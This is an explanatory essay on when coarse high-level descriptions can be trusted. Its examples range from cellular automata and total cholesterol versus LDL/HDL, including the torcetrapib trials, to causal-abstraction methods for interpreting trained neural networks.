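Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can predict it much faster than running it. He conjectured that most automata that look complicated are irreducible, and that irreducible systems are common in nature, which would explain why science struggles with them. Israeli and Goldenfeld object that scientists rarely want every detail. They found a coarse-graining even for rule 110, which can carry out any computation.

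In that case, however, the coarse model is almost trivial. A certain sequence of five cells can never arise under rule 110, so they coloured a block black if it contained this sequence and white otherwise. The coarse model correctly predicts that every block will be white from then on. Of Song and Grochow's 56 new links, 32 lead to rules that make every cell the same colour, and another 12 lead to the rule that leaves every cell unchanged. Even the summary of rule 146 has nothing more to predict once the solid black regions have gone. The count of 240 is therefore a poor guide to how many rules have a useful high-level model. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney use mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable provides about another, to relate valid coarse-grainings to the structures an observer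 can identify.

Rule 184 is a toy model of traffic in which a car, shown as a black cell, moves forward if the space ahead is free. Grouping the cells in pairs and recording whether each pair holds zero, one or two cars gives an exact three-state model that shows traffic jams, open road and flowing traffic. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a four-state version of a 14-state automaton that can imitate any other. The four-state version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure, but to find it they had to fill in some entries that the inventors of the 14-state automaton had left open in its rule table.

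Wolfram allowed that irreducible systems can have pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts exist for particular queries and starting states even though there is no general shortcut. For example, Life can contain a general-purpose computer, so no procedure can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. But dividing the number of generations by four is enough to predict where a lone glider will be.

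### Closed levels

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when a high-level process can run independently of the details beneath it, as software does, and define three kinds of closure.

A high level is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the complete low-level past does. With X for the low-level process, Z for the summary and I for mutual information, this means

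I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

Rosas and colleagues define causal closure by grouping histories according to how probable they make each future of the summary. They group complete low-level histories this way, then histories of the summary itself. The level is causally closed if the two sets of classes match one to one. Every difference that matters to the summary's future is then a difference in the summary itself, so controlling the low-level details as well would give no further control over that future. They prove that a level is causally closed if and only if it is informationally closed.

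The result holds for interventions only if X includes everything relevant, as Rosas and colleagues say. It is therefore consistent with the barometer example, in which the reading predicts rain but can't be used to prevent it. If X consisted of barometer readings and rainfall but left out air pressure, a level could meet their definition and still give the wrong answer about how pushing the needle would affect rainfall.

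The third kind, computational closure, concerns the simplest machine that can predict each process. A level is computationally closed if merging states of the low-level machine produces the high-level one. Every informationally closed summary of the present state is also computationally closed, but the converse is false. A grouping that yields a Markov chain only from particular starting distributions may be computationally closed without being informationally closed. Its predictions can fail if something pushes the system out of its usual long-run behaviour. A grouping that is lumpable in the stricter sense avoids this problem because it yields a Markov chain from every starting distribution.

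A level can be closed without being interesting. If part of a system is pure noise, that part is informationally closed, since nothing helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues identify this case by comparing the machines, since the machine for pure noise has only one state. A less trivial example is rule 150 on a ring, under which a cell becomes black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbors are black. Each black cell counts towards three new cells, and tripling a number doesn't change whether it is odd, so the total number of black cells stays odd or stays even. This one bit can be predicted perfectly from its current value, but it leaves out almost everything else about the ring.

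*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) objects that checks for closure or lumpability don't measure what a high level contributes causally beyond the low level, and gives an example of a perfectly consistent high level that contributes nothing. This objection matters for a theory of emergence, but closure matters more when deciding whether to trust a forecast, because it determines whether the detail left out could change the answer.

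Exact closure is also a very strict requirement. Suppose unseen debris destroys one glider in a hundred within 1,000 steps. Based only on its position and direction, a glider has a 99% chance of surviving, while the full grid determines whether it will. The two sides of the equation differ by about 0.08 bits, so the level isn't closed, although most forecasts from it are right. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) covers both strict and approximate closure, and notes that a better numerical score for the high-level description doesn't by itself establish strict closure.

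### Finding closed levels in advance

All these tests start with a proposed summary. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) describes a way to find candidates. If a symmetry of the system leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, treating all the states it connects as one group gives a level that is guaranteed to be informationally closed.

The Ehrenfest model of a gas has a symmetry of this kind. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule may move between two chambers. Suppose the chosen molecule always moves, and 30 of the 40 molecules are on the left. The number on the left then falls to 29 with a probability of 75% or rises to 31 with a probability of 25%. Swapping any two molecules does not change these probabilities, so the current number on the left is enough to predict how that number will change.

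Rosas and colleagues found that the energy of an Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, is a closed level, but their result depends on a symmetry. They assumed that rearranging the spins never changes the energy, which isn't true if each spin interacts only with its neighbours. In a large ring of "up" spins, one "down" spin has the same energy as five adjacent "down" spins, because both arrangements have two boundaries between up and down. Flipping one spin can remove both boundaries in the first case but not in the second. The energy alone therefore doesn't determine the probabilities of its next value.

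Rosas tested the idea on Hopfield networks, simple neural networks that retrieve stored patterns. The networks had 400 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Summaries based on these symmetries, such as which letter the network was closest to in any orientation, predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than random groupings with the same number of groups did. Random groupings are a weak baseline, so the experiment supports the theorem but doesn't show that symmetry finds the best summaries.

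The rule in Life is the same everywhere on the grid, so by Rosas's theorem one can predict a pattern's shape without knowing where it is. A glider forecast, by contrast, keeps the glider's position and ignores the rest of the grid. No symmetry of the rule justifies ignoring the rest of the grid, so one still has to check that the glider's path is clear.

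## Total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles called lipoproteins, mostly low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). On average, people with more LDL cholesterol have more heart disease, and people with more HDL cholesterol have less. Total cholesterol combines both in a single number, which helps predict who will develop heart disease but is a poor guide to how a diet or drug will affect the risk.

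For simplicity, suppose a person's risk score is LDL − HDL, with both in milligrams per decilitre. In a town where everyone's HDL is 60, the score is always the total minus 120, so the total predicts it perfectly. If HDL varies, but less than LDL does, the total is still useful. For example, suppose the two are independent and normally distributed, LDL with a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 35, and HDL with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15. People with a total of 180 then score about 14 points lower on average than people with a total of 200.

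Suppose a patient has an LDL of 140 and an HDL of 60, and so a total of 200 and a score of 80. If a doctor brings the total down to 180 by lowering LDL, the score falls to 60. If the doctor lowers HDL instead, the score rises to 100. Setting total cholesterol to 180 therefore has no definite effect on risk, because the risk can rise or fall depending on how the doctor does it. This differs from the case of the barometer, where pushing the needle has no effect on the weather at all.

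*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) recounts that some diet experiments found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, while others found the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the use of total cholesterol, because a diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL both raise the total.

### One instruction, several interventions

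Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention ambiguous if fixing a variable's value leaves open the values of the causes beneath it. They give an invented example in which HDL and LDL can each be low or high:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
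| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Among people with medium total cholesterol, 61% have heart disease, compared with 48% of the whole population. But if a treatment moves someone to a medium total, their chance of heart disease becomes either 10% or 80%.

A statistician asked to predict the effect of setting the total to medium could report both figures, average them using a guess about how likely each route is, or answer "can't tell". Spirtes and Scheines warn against reporting only one figure, which is what a randomised trial would do. The trial would correctly measure the effect of the drug the patients took, but nobody could tell from its results that another drug with the same effect on the total might have the opposite effect on heart disease.

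Whether an intervention is ambiguous also depends on the query. In a second version of the example, both medium rows have a 30% chance of heart disease, so setting the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. Its effect on another disease, which only HDL causes, is still ambiguous, because the chance of that disease is 90% if HDL is high and 20% if it is low.

Total cholesterol also includes a third part, the cholesterol in very low-density lipoprotein. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) points out that if a modeller sets the total to a new value but keeps the equations for all three parts, the equations contradict one another, so the modeller has to choose which part to adjust. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that neither an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease nor an arrow in the other direction gives a valid causal model,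 even though the two are correlated. The total is still useful for measurement, since laboratories use it to estimate LDL by subtraction.

### Two routes that must agree

Rubenstein and colleagues turned this into a formal test. In their framework, a causal model has equations for how the variables depend on one another, a probability distribution for outside influences, and a list of the interventions it covers. Let f be the summary that turns low-level states into high-level ones, and let ω translate each low-level intervention into a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every intervention i on the list,

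f(P_low[after i]) = P_high[after ω(i)].

The left side is the effect of the intervention, worked out in full detail and then summarised. The right side is the effect that the high-level model predicts after the intervention is translated into its terms. For the patient with a total of 200, both ways of reaching 180 translate into the same high-level intervention, so the right side must be the same for both. The left side gives a score of 60 for one and 100 for the other, so no equation that links risk to the total can make the two sides equal in both cases.

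The translation must also preserve how interventions build on one another. After lowering the patient's HDL to 40, a doctor can lower LDL to 100 without undoing the first step. But the first step sets the total to 180, and the two together set it to 140, so at the level of the total, the second step undoes the first. If a high-level model passes both parts of the test, we can use it to work out the effects of interventions, singly or in sequence, without returning to the details. Rubenstein and colleagues call this causal consistency.

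Sums and averages sometimes predict the effects of interventions reliably. Suppose three taps feed two tanks, and each tap divides its water between the tanks in its own fixed proportions. An extra litre from any tap raises the average volume in the tanks by half a litre, so the average flow predicts the average volume no matter which taps the water comes from. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averaging works in linear models like this one if every low-level cause has the same total effect on the outcomes. LDL and HDL do not meet this condition because LDL raises the risk score and HDL lowers it.

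Whether total cholesterol passes also depends on which interventions are on the list. In the town where everyone's HDL is 60, it would pass if doctors could change only LDL. If a new drug changed HDL, the same model would fail, even though the biology was the same.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) showed that the test is too easy to pass. If the list of interventions is empty and the outside influences can take only one setting, any two models, even unrelated ones, count as exact transformations of each other. Beckers and Halpern therefore require agreement for every probability distribution over the outside influences. They also stop the modeller from choosing ω freely, because a convenient choice can hide differences between two models. Instead, the summary determines which low-level interventions count as setting a high-level variable. Fixing both HDL and LDL counts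 as setting the total, but lowering HDL alone does not, because LDL can still vary.

Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction strong if every intervention that can be described in the high-level model corresponds to one in the low-level model. Their example of a useful summary that fails this condition counts the black pixels in the upper half of a picture and those in the left half. In a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, making the whole upper half black also puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half, so one can't set the first number without restricting the second. They expect the most useful case to be constructive abstraction, a special case of strong abstraction in which each high-level variable summarises a separate group of low-level variables.

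Researchers have since proposed many more definitions. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) note that there is no consensus on which one suits which situation. They show that several, including some used to interpret trained neural networks, are special cases of a single rule that two routes must give the same result.

### Averaging over the ways to act

Few high-level models in science match a more detailed model exactly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) grade a high-level model by the largest possible gap between its predictions and those of the detailed model. Total cholesterol does very badly by this standard. If LDL and HDL can each be anything from 0 to 180, a total of 180 allows risk scores from −180 to 180. The forecast with the smallest worst-case error is 0, which can still be wrong by 180.

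Beckers and colleagues point out that the worst case is often irrelevant. A room could in principle average 70 °F with one corner superheated and the rest frozen, but a heater with a fan doesn't heat it that way. They therefore assign a probability to each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention, and average the error using those probabilities. Suppose nine in ten treatments that bring our patient's total to 180 work through LDL, and the rest through HDL. A model that forecasts a score of 60 is then wrong by 4 points on average, though it is wrong by 40 for one patient in ten.

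In a 2020 review of Beckers and Halpern's definitions, Wentworth proposed a weaker requirement than exact agreement. Setting a high-level variable means sampling from the low-level states compatible with the new value, and the two levels need to agree only on the resulting probabilities. If the sampling follows the natural mix of LDL and HDL in the population, setting everyone's total to 180 instead of 200 lowers the average score by about 14, the same as the difference between people who already have those totals. Setting total cholesterol then has a definite effect, but no drug works by drawing new LDL and HDL levels at random from the population. The definition seems better suited to gases, because molecular collisions soon spread the energy from a heater much as a random draw would.

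In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) let the sampling depend on circumstances. In their example, two insurance companies sell the same two cheap plans, one that pays 90% of claims and one that pays 10%. The first company sells the better plan four times as often as the worse one, and the second company does the reverse. A customer put on "a cheap plan" therefore has a 74% chance of a successful claim at the first company and a 26% chance at the second.

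In the detailed model, the company affects claims only through the plan. Once the summary merges the cheap plans, the high-level model needs a direct arrow from company to claims, because the company is now evidence about which cheap plan the customer has. The 74% figure is reliable only while the company keeps selling the two plans in the same proportions. Xia and Bareinboim prove which arrows a lossy summary makes necessary. They tested this on images of coloured digits, using a summary that recorded only whether the colour was light or dark. A model with the extra arrow became more accurate with more data, but a model without it never learned the right answer.

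### The drug that raised HDL

Even after total cholesterol was split into LDL and HDL, HDL turned out to be too coarse. The drug torcetrapib blocks a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL. In the ILLUMINATE trial, reported in 2007, Philip Barter and colleagues randomly assigned 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease to take either torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established drug for lowering LDL, or atorvastatin alone. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking torcetrapib.

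After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. Although both changes should have reduced the risk, 93 patients in this group died, compared with 59 in the other, and the rate of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, was 25% higher. The drug's maker, Pfizer, stopped the trial early, in December 2006.

This doesn't prove that raising HDL is useless, because torcetrapib had other effects that could have outweighed a benefit from HDL. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg on average and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Later drugs of the same type had little or no effect on blood pressure, so their trials were a fairer test. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about a third and left LDL almost unchanged, and a trial of nearly 16,000 patients, reported in 2012, found no benefit. Evacetrapib more than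 doubled HDL and also lowered LDL, but it didn't prevent heart attacks or strokes either. Anacetrapib reduced major coronary events by 9%, but its effect on LDL and similar particles was enough to explain that.

Genetic studies avoid the side effects of a particular drug. People inherit gene variants largely at random, so comparing people with and without a variant that raises HDL is a little like a lifelong trial. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues used data on about 116,000 people to study a variant that raises HDL without much effect on other blood fats. Based on the usual association between HDL and heart attacks, carriers should have had a 13% lower risk, but their risk was the same as everyone else's. Variants that raise LDL did increase the risk.

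In 2016 Paolo Zanoni and colleagues reported on a rare genetic variant that damages the receptor the liver uses to take cholesterol out of HDL. Carriers had more HDL cholesterol and about 80% higher odds of coronary heart disease than non-carriers, though that figure is imprecise because the variant is rare.

One explanation is that HDL cholesterol is like the barometer, a sign of good health that doesn't cause it. Another is that "raise HDL" is ambiguous, since the level rises whether the particles collect more cholesterol from the arteries or the liver removes less. Anand Rohatgi and colleagues (2014) found some support for the second explanation by measuring how well people's HDL draws cholesterol out of cells. The quarter of people with the highest capacity had 67% fewer cardiovascular events than the quarter with the lowest, after adjustment for HDL level. But this is only an association,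 like the earlier evidence that made the level of HDL look promising.

LDL has predicted the effects of treatment much better than total cholesterol because different ways of lowering it have similar effects. In 2016 Michael Silverman and colleagues combined 49 trials and compared statins with other treatments that help the liver remove LDL from the blood. For each reduction in LDL of about 39 milligrams per decilitre, major vascular events fell by 23% with statins and by 25% with the other treatments. A future drug could still be an exception, but the agreement between several treatments is good evidence that lowering LDL has a well-defined effect.

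### How much detail a cause needs

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with neither too much nor too little detail. He imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red. "Scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, and "coloured" is too general, since it would have ignored blue.

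Total cholesterol is too general in this sense. Rubenstein and colleagues' test detects that fault but not excess detail, because every model is an exact transformation of itself. Proportionality therefore adds a reason to prefer the simpler of two models that work equally well.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober (2012) reject proportionality as a condition on causation, because the triangle's being scarlet surely made the pigeon peck, even if "red" is more informative. Laura Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that proportionality doesn't reliably favour the more general description. If we consider only scarlet and cyan as possible colours, "scarlet" passes the test as well as "red" does, because switching to the alternative stops the pecking in both cases. Proportionality can also favour strange causes. If the pigeon had also learned to peck at the sound of a bell, the most proportional cause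 would be "a red object or a bell".

These objections are strong against proportionality as a theory of what causes are, but weaker against it as advice on choosing variables for a stated set of interventions. For that use, Franklin-Hall's point is a practical warning that a variable which seems to have the right amount of detail may have too little once someone invents a new way of changing it.

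### Learning the summary from data

Most methods for learning causal abstractions need data or other information about both levels, so someone must already have chosen the high-level variables. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn those variables from low-level data alone. They assume the low-level variables affect one another only through a few hidden factors. For 100 genes, a table of which gene affects which has 10,000 entries. If every effect passes through one of five factors, two tables of 500 entries are enough, one showing which genes influence each factor and the other showing which genes respond to it.

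Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors then form a causal abstraction that meets Beckers and Halpern's requirement of agreement for every distribution of outside influences. To identify the factors from data, they also assume that each has "anchors", variables that influence or respond to only that factor. In the toy example, a single factor between cholesterol and heart disease would have to be LDL − HDL or something equivalent, because total cholesterol can't transmit the effect. Saulus and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with known answers and on a neural network that does arithmetic, where they could only judge the results by inspection. The theorem doesn't apply if some effects bypass the factors, which may be hard to check in a poorly understood system.

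Researchers may also have several detailed models that each cover part of a system. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) describe one model that covers hunting, squirrels, deer and berry bushes, and another that covers wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer. They fit both into a coarser model of the ecosystem, which treats both species as "deer", so that researchers can combine the data. Merging the two deer species is safe only if hunting or wolves affect the rest of the system in the same way whichever species they reduce.

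### Cutting traffic emissions by a fifth

City planners also set targets for totals. Xie, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Fine-Grained Intervention Effects in High-Level Urban Air Quality Models*, point out that an instruction to cut transport emissions by 20% is ambiguous in Spirtes and Scheines's sense. A city could restrict goods vehicles during the morning peak or reduce emissions from all vehicles, and the resulting patterns of pollution would differ. Similarly, two mixtures with the same total of volatile organic compounds can produce different amounts of ozone, because some of the compounds are more reactive than others.

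Xie and colleagues also derive limits on how coarse a model can be in space and time. Its time steps must be long enough for the processes it averages over to settle, but short enough that pollution doesn't travel further in one step than the model allows for. A wind of 3 metres per second carries pollution almost 11 km in an hour, so an hourly model that links each one-kilometre square only to its immediate neighbours would miss many upwind sources. The error may not show in the model's forecasts, because fitting the model to data can compensate for it. Several models can match the measured pollution equally well and still predict different effects from a traffic restriction.

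They tested their approach on an artificial city where unrecorded construction work raised both nitrogen oxides and fine particles. A model that left out the construction made errors in a recognisable pattern, which revealed that something was missing. With construction included, the model could estimate how much a 20% cut in traffic emissions would reduce each pollutant. The method gave no estimate for another intervention because the observations could not determine its effect.

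## A neural network described by the algorithm it runs

A processor's designers decide which voltages stand for 0 and 1, so they know how its states correspond to those of a program. Nobody makes such decisions for a trained neural network. It consists of layers of units, and each unit adds up the outputs of the previous layer, using weights that training has adjusted until the network gives the right answers. Researchers often describe the trained network as an algorithm, for example one that compares two inputs and then uses the comparison. This description is an abstraction because it replaces thousands of activations (the outputs of individual units) with a few variables. People use it to predict the network's answers to new inputs and the effects of changing its activations, but it is hard to say what makes the description true.

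### Mappings that come too easily

On a simple account, a system runs a program if we can pair its states with the program's so that both go through the same sequence. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost anything meets this condition. Suppose a program alternates between "on" and "off", and a stone cools through four temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures "on" and the other two "off", the stone goes through on, off, on, off, just as the program does. Other labels would match the stone to a different program.

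These labels cover only what the stone actually did. If somebody forces the program into "off" a minute early, it will go to "on" next, but we can't work out from the labels how to do the same to the stone or what would happen afterwards. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping must also hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. He showed that any system with a clock and a dial can still meet this condition for programs with no inputs and a single undivided state, so he also required the program's state to have several components. Each must correspond to a separate part of the system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do.

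Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this requirement precise with Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction. Each high-level variable gets a separate group of low-level variables, though some low-level variables may belong to no group. As in the test that total cholesterol failed, the high-level model must then be an exact transformation of the low-level one, here for interventions that set whole groups.

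### A network with three equality gates

One example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A circuit can solve it with three gates that each compare two values. Gate B1 outputs 1 if the inputs x1 and x2 are equal, B2 does the same for x3 and x4, and C outputs 1 if B1 and B2 are equal.

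Geiger and colleagues then give a small neural network that does the same job for inputs of 0 or 1. Its units are of a common type called ReLU, which output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first hidden layer has four units:

H1 = max(0, x1 − x2), H2 = max(0, x2 − x1),
H3 = max(0, x3 − x4), H4 = max(0, x4 − x3).

Let p = H1 + H2, the size of the difference in the first pair, and q = H3 + H4, the same for the second. Another layer of four units calculates max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q, and the output is

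Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99 × (p + q)).

(The paper prints the last weight as +0.99, but the example works only with a minus sign.) The circuit is a constructive abstraction of this network under the following mapping:

| Variable in the circuit | Units in the network | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | H1 and H2 | 1 if they are equal |
| B2 | H3 and H4 | 1 if they are equal |
| C | Y | 1 if Y is 0 |

H1 and H2 are never both positive, so they are equal only if both are 0, which means x1 = x2. When the inputs differ, the summary discards which one was larger. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer.

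To test the mapping, one can use an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have had with a different input. Take the input (0, 0, 1, 0). The first pair is equal and the second is not, so the circuit answers 0. In the network, p = 0 and q = 1, so Y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which also means 0. Now take B1 from a run on (1, 0, 1, 1), where the first pair is unequal. In the circuit, B1 changes to 0, B2 is still 0, and the answer becomes 1. The corresponding change in the network copies H1 = 1 and H2 = 0 from the second run and leaves H3 = 1 and H4 = 0 as they were. Then p = q = 1 and

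Y = max(0, 0 − 1.98) = 0,

which means 1, as the circuit predicts.

With inputs of 0 or 1, p and q can each be only 0 or 1, even after a swap. Y is 0 when p and q are equal and 0.01 when they differ, so the circuit correctly predicts the result of every possible swap. Its predictions are not reliable for activations that no input produces. If someone sets H1 and H2 both to 1, the rule gives B1 = 1, but p becomes 2 and the network behaves as if the first pair were unequal. Inputs other than 0 and 1 can also cause errors. If the first pair differs by 1 and the second by 0.004, Y is about 0.002, so the network wrongly outputs "no".

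### Searching for an algorithm in a trained network

For larger networks, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. For a task with two equally common answers, guessing scores about 50%. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether such interpretations are unique, explains that a perfect score for every variable means that every intervention has the same effect on the network as on the algorithm.

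Training rarely gives each variable its own units. It tends to spread a variable over many units and to use each unit for several variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory behind these tests, has a simple example in which two units hold two bits, x1 and x2, on axes tilted by 20 degrees:

y1 = 0.94 × x1 + 0.34 × x2
y2 = −0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2.

Copying y1 from another run affects both bits. To change only x1, one can rotate both runs' activations back by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate from the other run, and rotate the result forward by 20 degrees.

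The method of distributed alignment search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds a suitable rotation automatically:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates for each variable.
2. Pick two inputs, swap a variable between them in the algorithm, and record its answer.
3. Rotate the layer's activations for both inputs, swap the corresponding coordinates, rotate back and run the rest of the network.
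4. Adjust the rotation, but not the network, so that the network's answer is more likely to match the algorithm's. Repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The alignment is then scored on pairs that were not used in the search. In a network trained on the equality task, assigning units directly to variables had failed to reveal the circuit, but rotation produced a perfect alignment. The paper also found a perfect alignment for lexical entailment, in which one word implies another, as "puppy" implies "dog", but further analysis showed that this representation was made up of representations of the individual words. A perfect score for one algorithm therefore doesn't rule out a more detailed account of the same activations. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made the search practical for the language model Alpaca by also learning how many coordinates to assign to each variable.

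The search can also use transformations other than rotations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general form in which a learnable, invertible function transforms the activations. The function's output has a separate set of coordinates for each variable, and another set for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

### Any network, any algorithm

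Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if this function can be arbitrarily complex. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
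- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

The proof constructs the map for each layer. A unit's activation can be any real number, and there are far more real numbers than inputs, so the map can give each input its own code and write a version of it into every new coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, which is enough to calculate any variable of any algorithm. A swap creates a combination that no input produces, such as the code for input 3 in one coordinate and the code for input 7 in the others. This combination has no activations assigned to it yet, so the map can assign ones that make the network output the algorithm's answer. The map is in effect a lookup table of the right answers, which the network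 only passes on.

The conditions are fairly easy to meet. Texts and digital images meet the first because they can be numbered. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second before training if their activations have unlimited precision. Some language models fail the third because no activations make them produce certain words, but this seems to be rare in practice.

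The small equality network doesn't meet the second condition, since an input that starts with 0, 0 gives the same activations as one that starts with 1, 1. Suppose an algorithm begins by copying x1, and a swap sets the copy to 1. The swap should make the first pair unequal if the input starts with 0, 0 and leave it equal if the input starts with 1, 1. But identical activations can only lead to identical answers, so no map, however complex, can fit this algorithm to the network. The theorem therefore depends on the network keeping all the information about its input, and a network that discards information rules out some algorithms.

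Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be found in practice by repeating the equality experiment with numerical inputs and a trained network that was right over 99% of the time. When they used rotations, the circuit's score fell substantially in the third layer, as if the two separate comparisons were no longer there, but it was nearly perfect in every layer when the map was a flexible invertible neural network. An algorithm that starts by copying the first input scored about 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the activations did contain this input and that the learned maps weren't powerful enough to use it. In an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still gave the circuit a score of over 80%.

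Sutter and colleagues then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences that mention two people, one of whom later gives something to the other. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the larger models learned the task, but with a flexible map, the algorithm scored 100% even on untrained models of every size.

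The score can be higher than the network's own accuracy because it counts only answers after a swap. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its usual answer, right or wrong. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the right answer. The 100% score therefore reflects what the map can do and is almost no evidence of how the untrained models work.

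### Why a limit on maps needs a defence

The proof fails if the maps are limited to rotations, or to linear maps more generally. On a layer of 16 units, 120 numbers determine a rotation. Its effect on 16 independent patterns of activation determines its effect on all others, so it can't be adjusted separately for each new combination. If one rotation gives the right answer for thousands of different swaps, that success must come mostly from how the network already organises its activations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the score with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did, while a complex map scored almost perfectly from the start.

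The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and networks compute non-linear functions, so a search limited to linear maps may miss some variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store each symbol as the direction of an activation vector and the symbol's position in the sequence as the vector's magnitude. A rotation can't put direction and magnitude into separate coordinates. If researchers allow any map to avoid missing such cases, they can find any algorithm they like. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

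One argument for linear maps is that each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer, so later layers can easily use information stored in a linear form. Linear maps have also worked for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and much else, and Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that has needed a non-linear map. However, most of the studies they list looked only for linear structure, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to favour linear maps because their scores follow the model's training, but say they have no formal argument for this intuition. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may perform part of the computation attributed to the model.

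The same problem came up earlier with probes, small models that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to calculate the variable itself, even if the network doesn't use it. Researchers proposed penalties for complex probes and tests of how much a probe could memorise, but never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Interventions were meant to avoid this problem by showing what a network uses, but the theorem shows that the problem returns when the map is powerful enough.

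### Judging a mapping by what it predicts

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem in their reply. They count a network as implementing an algorithm whenever an invertible map followed by a constructive abstraction connects the two, because such a map gives someone real control over the network. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. A good explanation should also let us predict how the network will behave on untried inputs or after further training.

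They test intuitions about this with another circuit for the equality task. Gate D1 compares the first pair, gate D2 calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. No gate compares the second pair, but checking whether D1 equals D2 gives the result of that comparison. Setting B1 to 0 without affecting B2 requires setting D1 to 0 and rewiring D2 to report whether the second pair is unequal. If such contrived operations are allowed, the circuit implements the three-gate algorithm, although many people would deny that it really does.

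Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, analyse an almost identical case. They start with groups of coordinates that each represent one variable. They prove that changing the coordinates within each group in any invertible way, then rearranging the groups, preserves every constructive abstraction built on them, as long as one keeps track of where each group has gone. Any other invertible change destroys at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others. Mixing groups can turn "set this variable to 0" into an operation that depends on the current state, like the rewiring of D2. Researchers who already have the right groups can use the theorem to determine which changes are harmless, but they can't use it to find the groups. A ban on all mixing of units would also exclude the rotations that revealed the circuit in the trained network.

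One way to choose between mappings is to test their predictions. Suppose a child has learned the equality task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she uses the three-gate algorithm, she should be able to do the task with arrows straight away, because she only has to feed a new kind of comparison into B2. Geiger and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models. Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to find variables, then used those variables to predict whether a model would answer variants of a question correctly. In one question, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and a variant gave the price in Turkish lira.

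An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. They trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, and it scored low. A lookup table for Juana and Kristi would fail in the same way on names it doesn't contain. If the map had found a variable in the model for which person is the giver, the change of names shouldn't have mattered.

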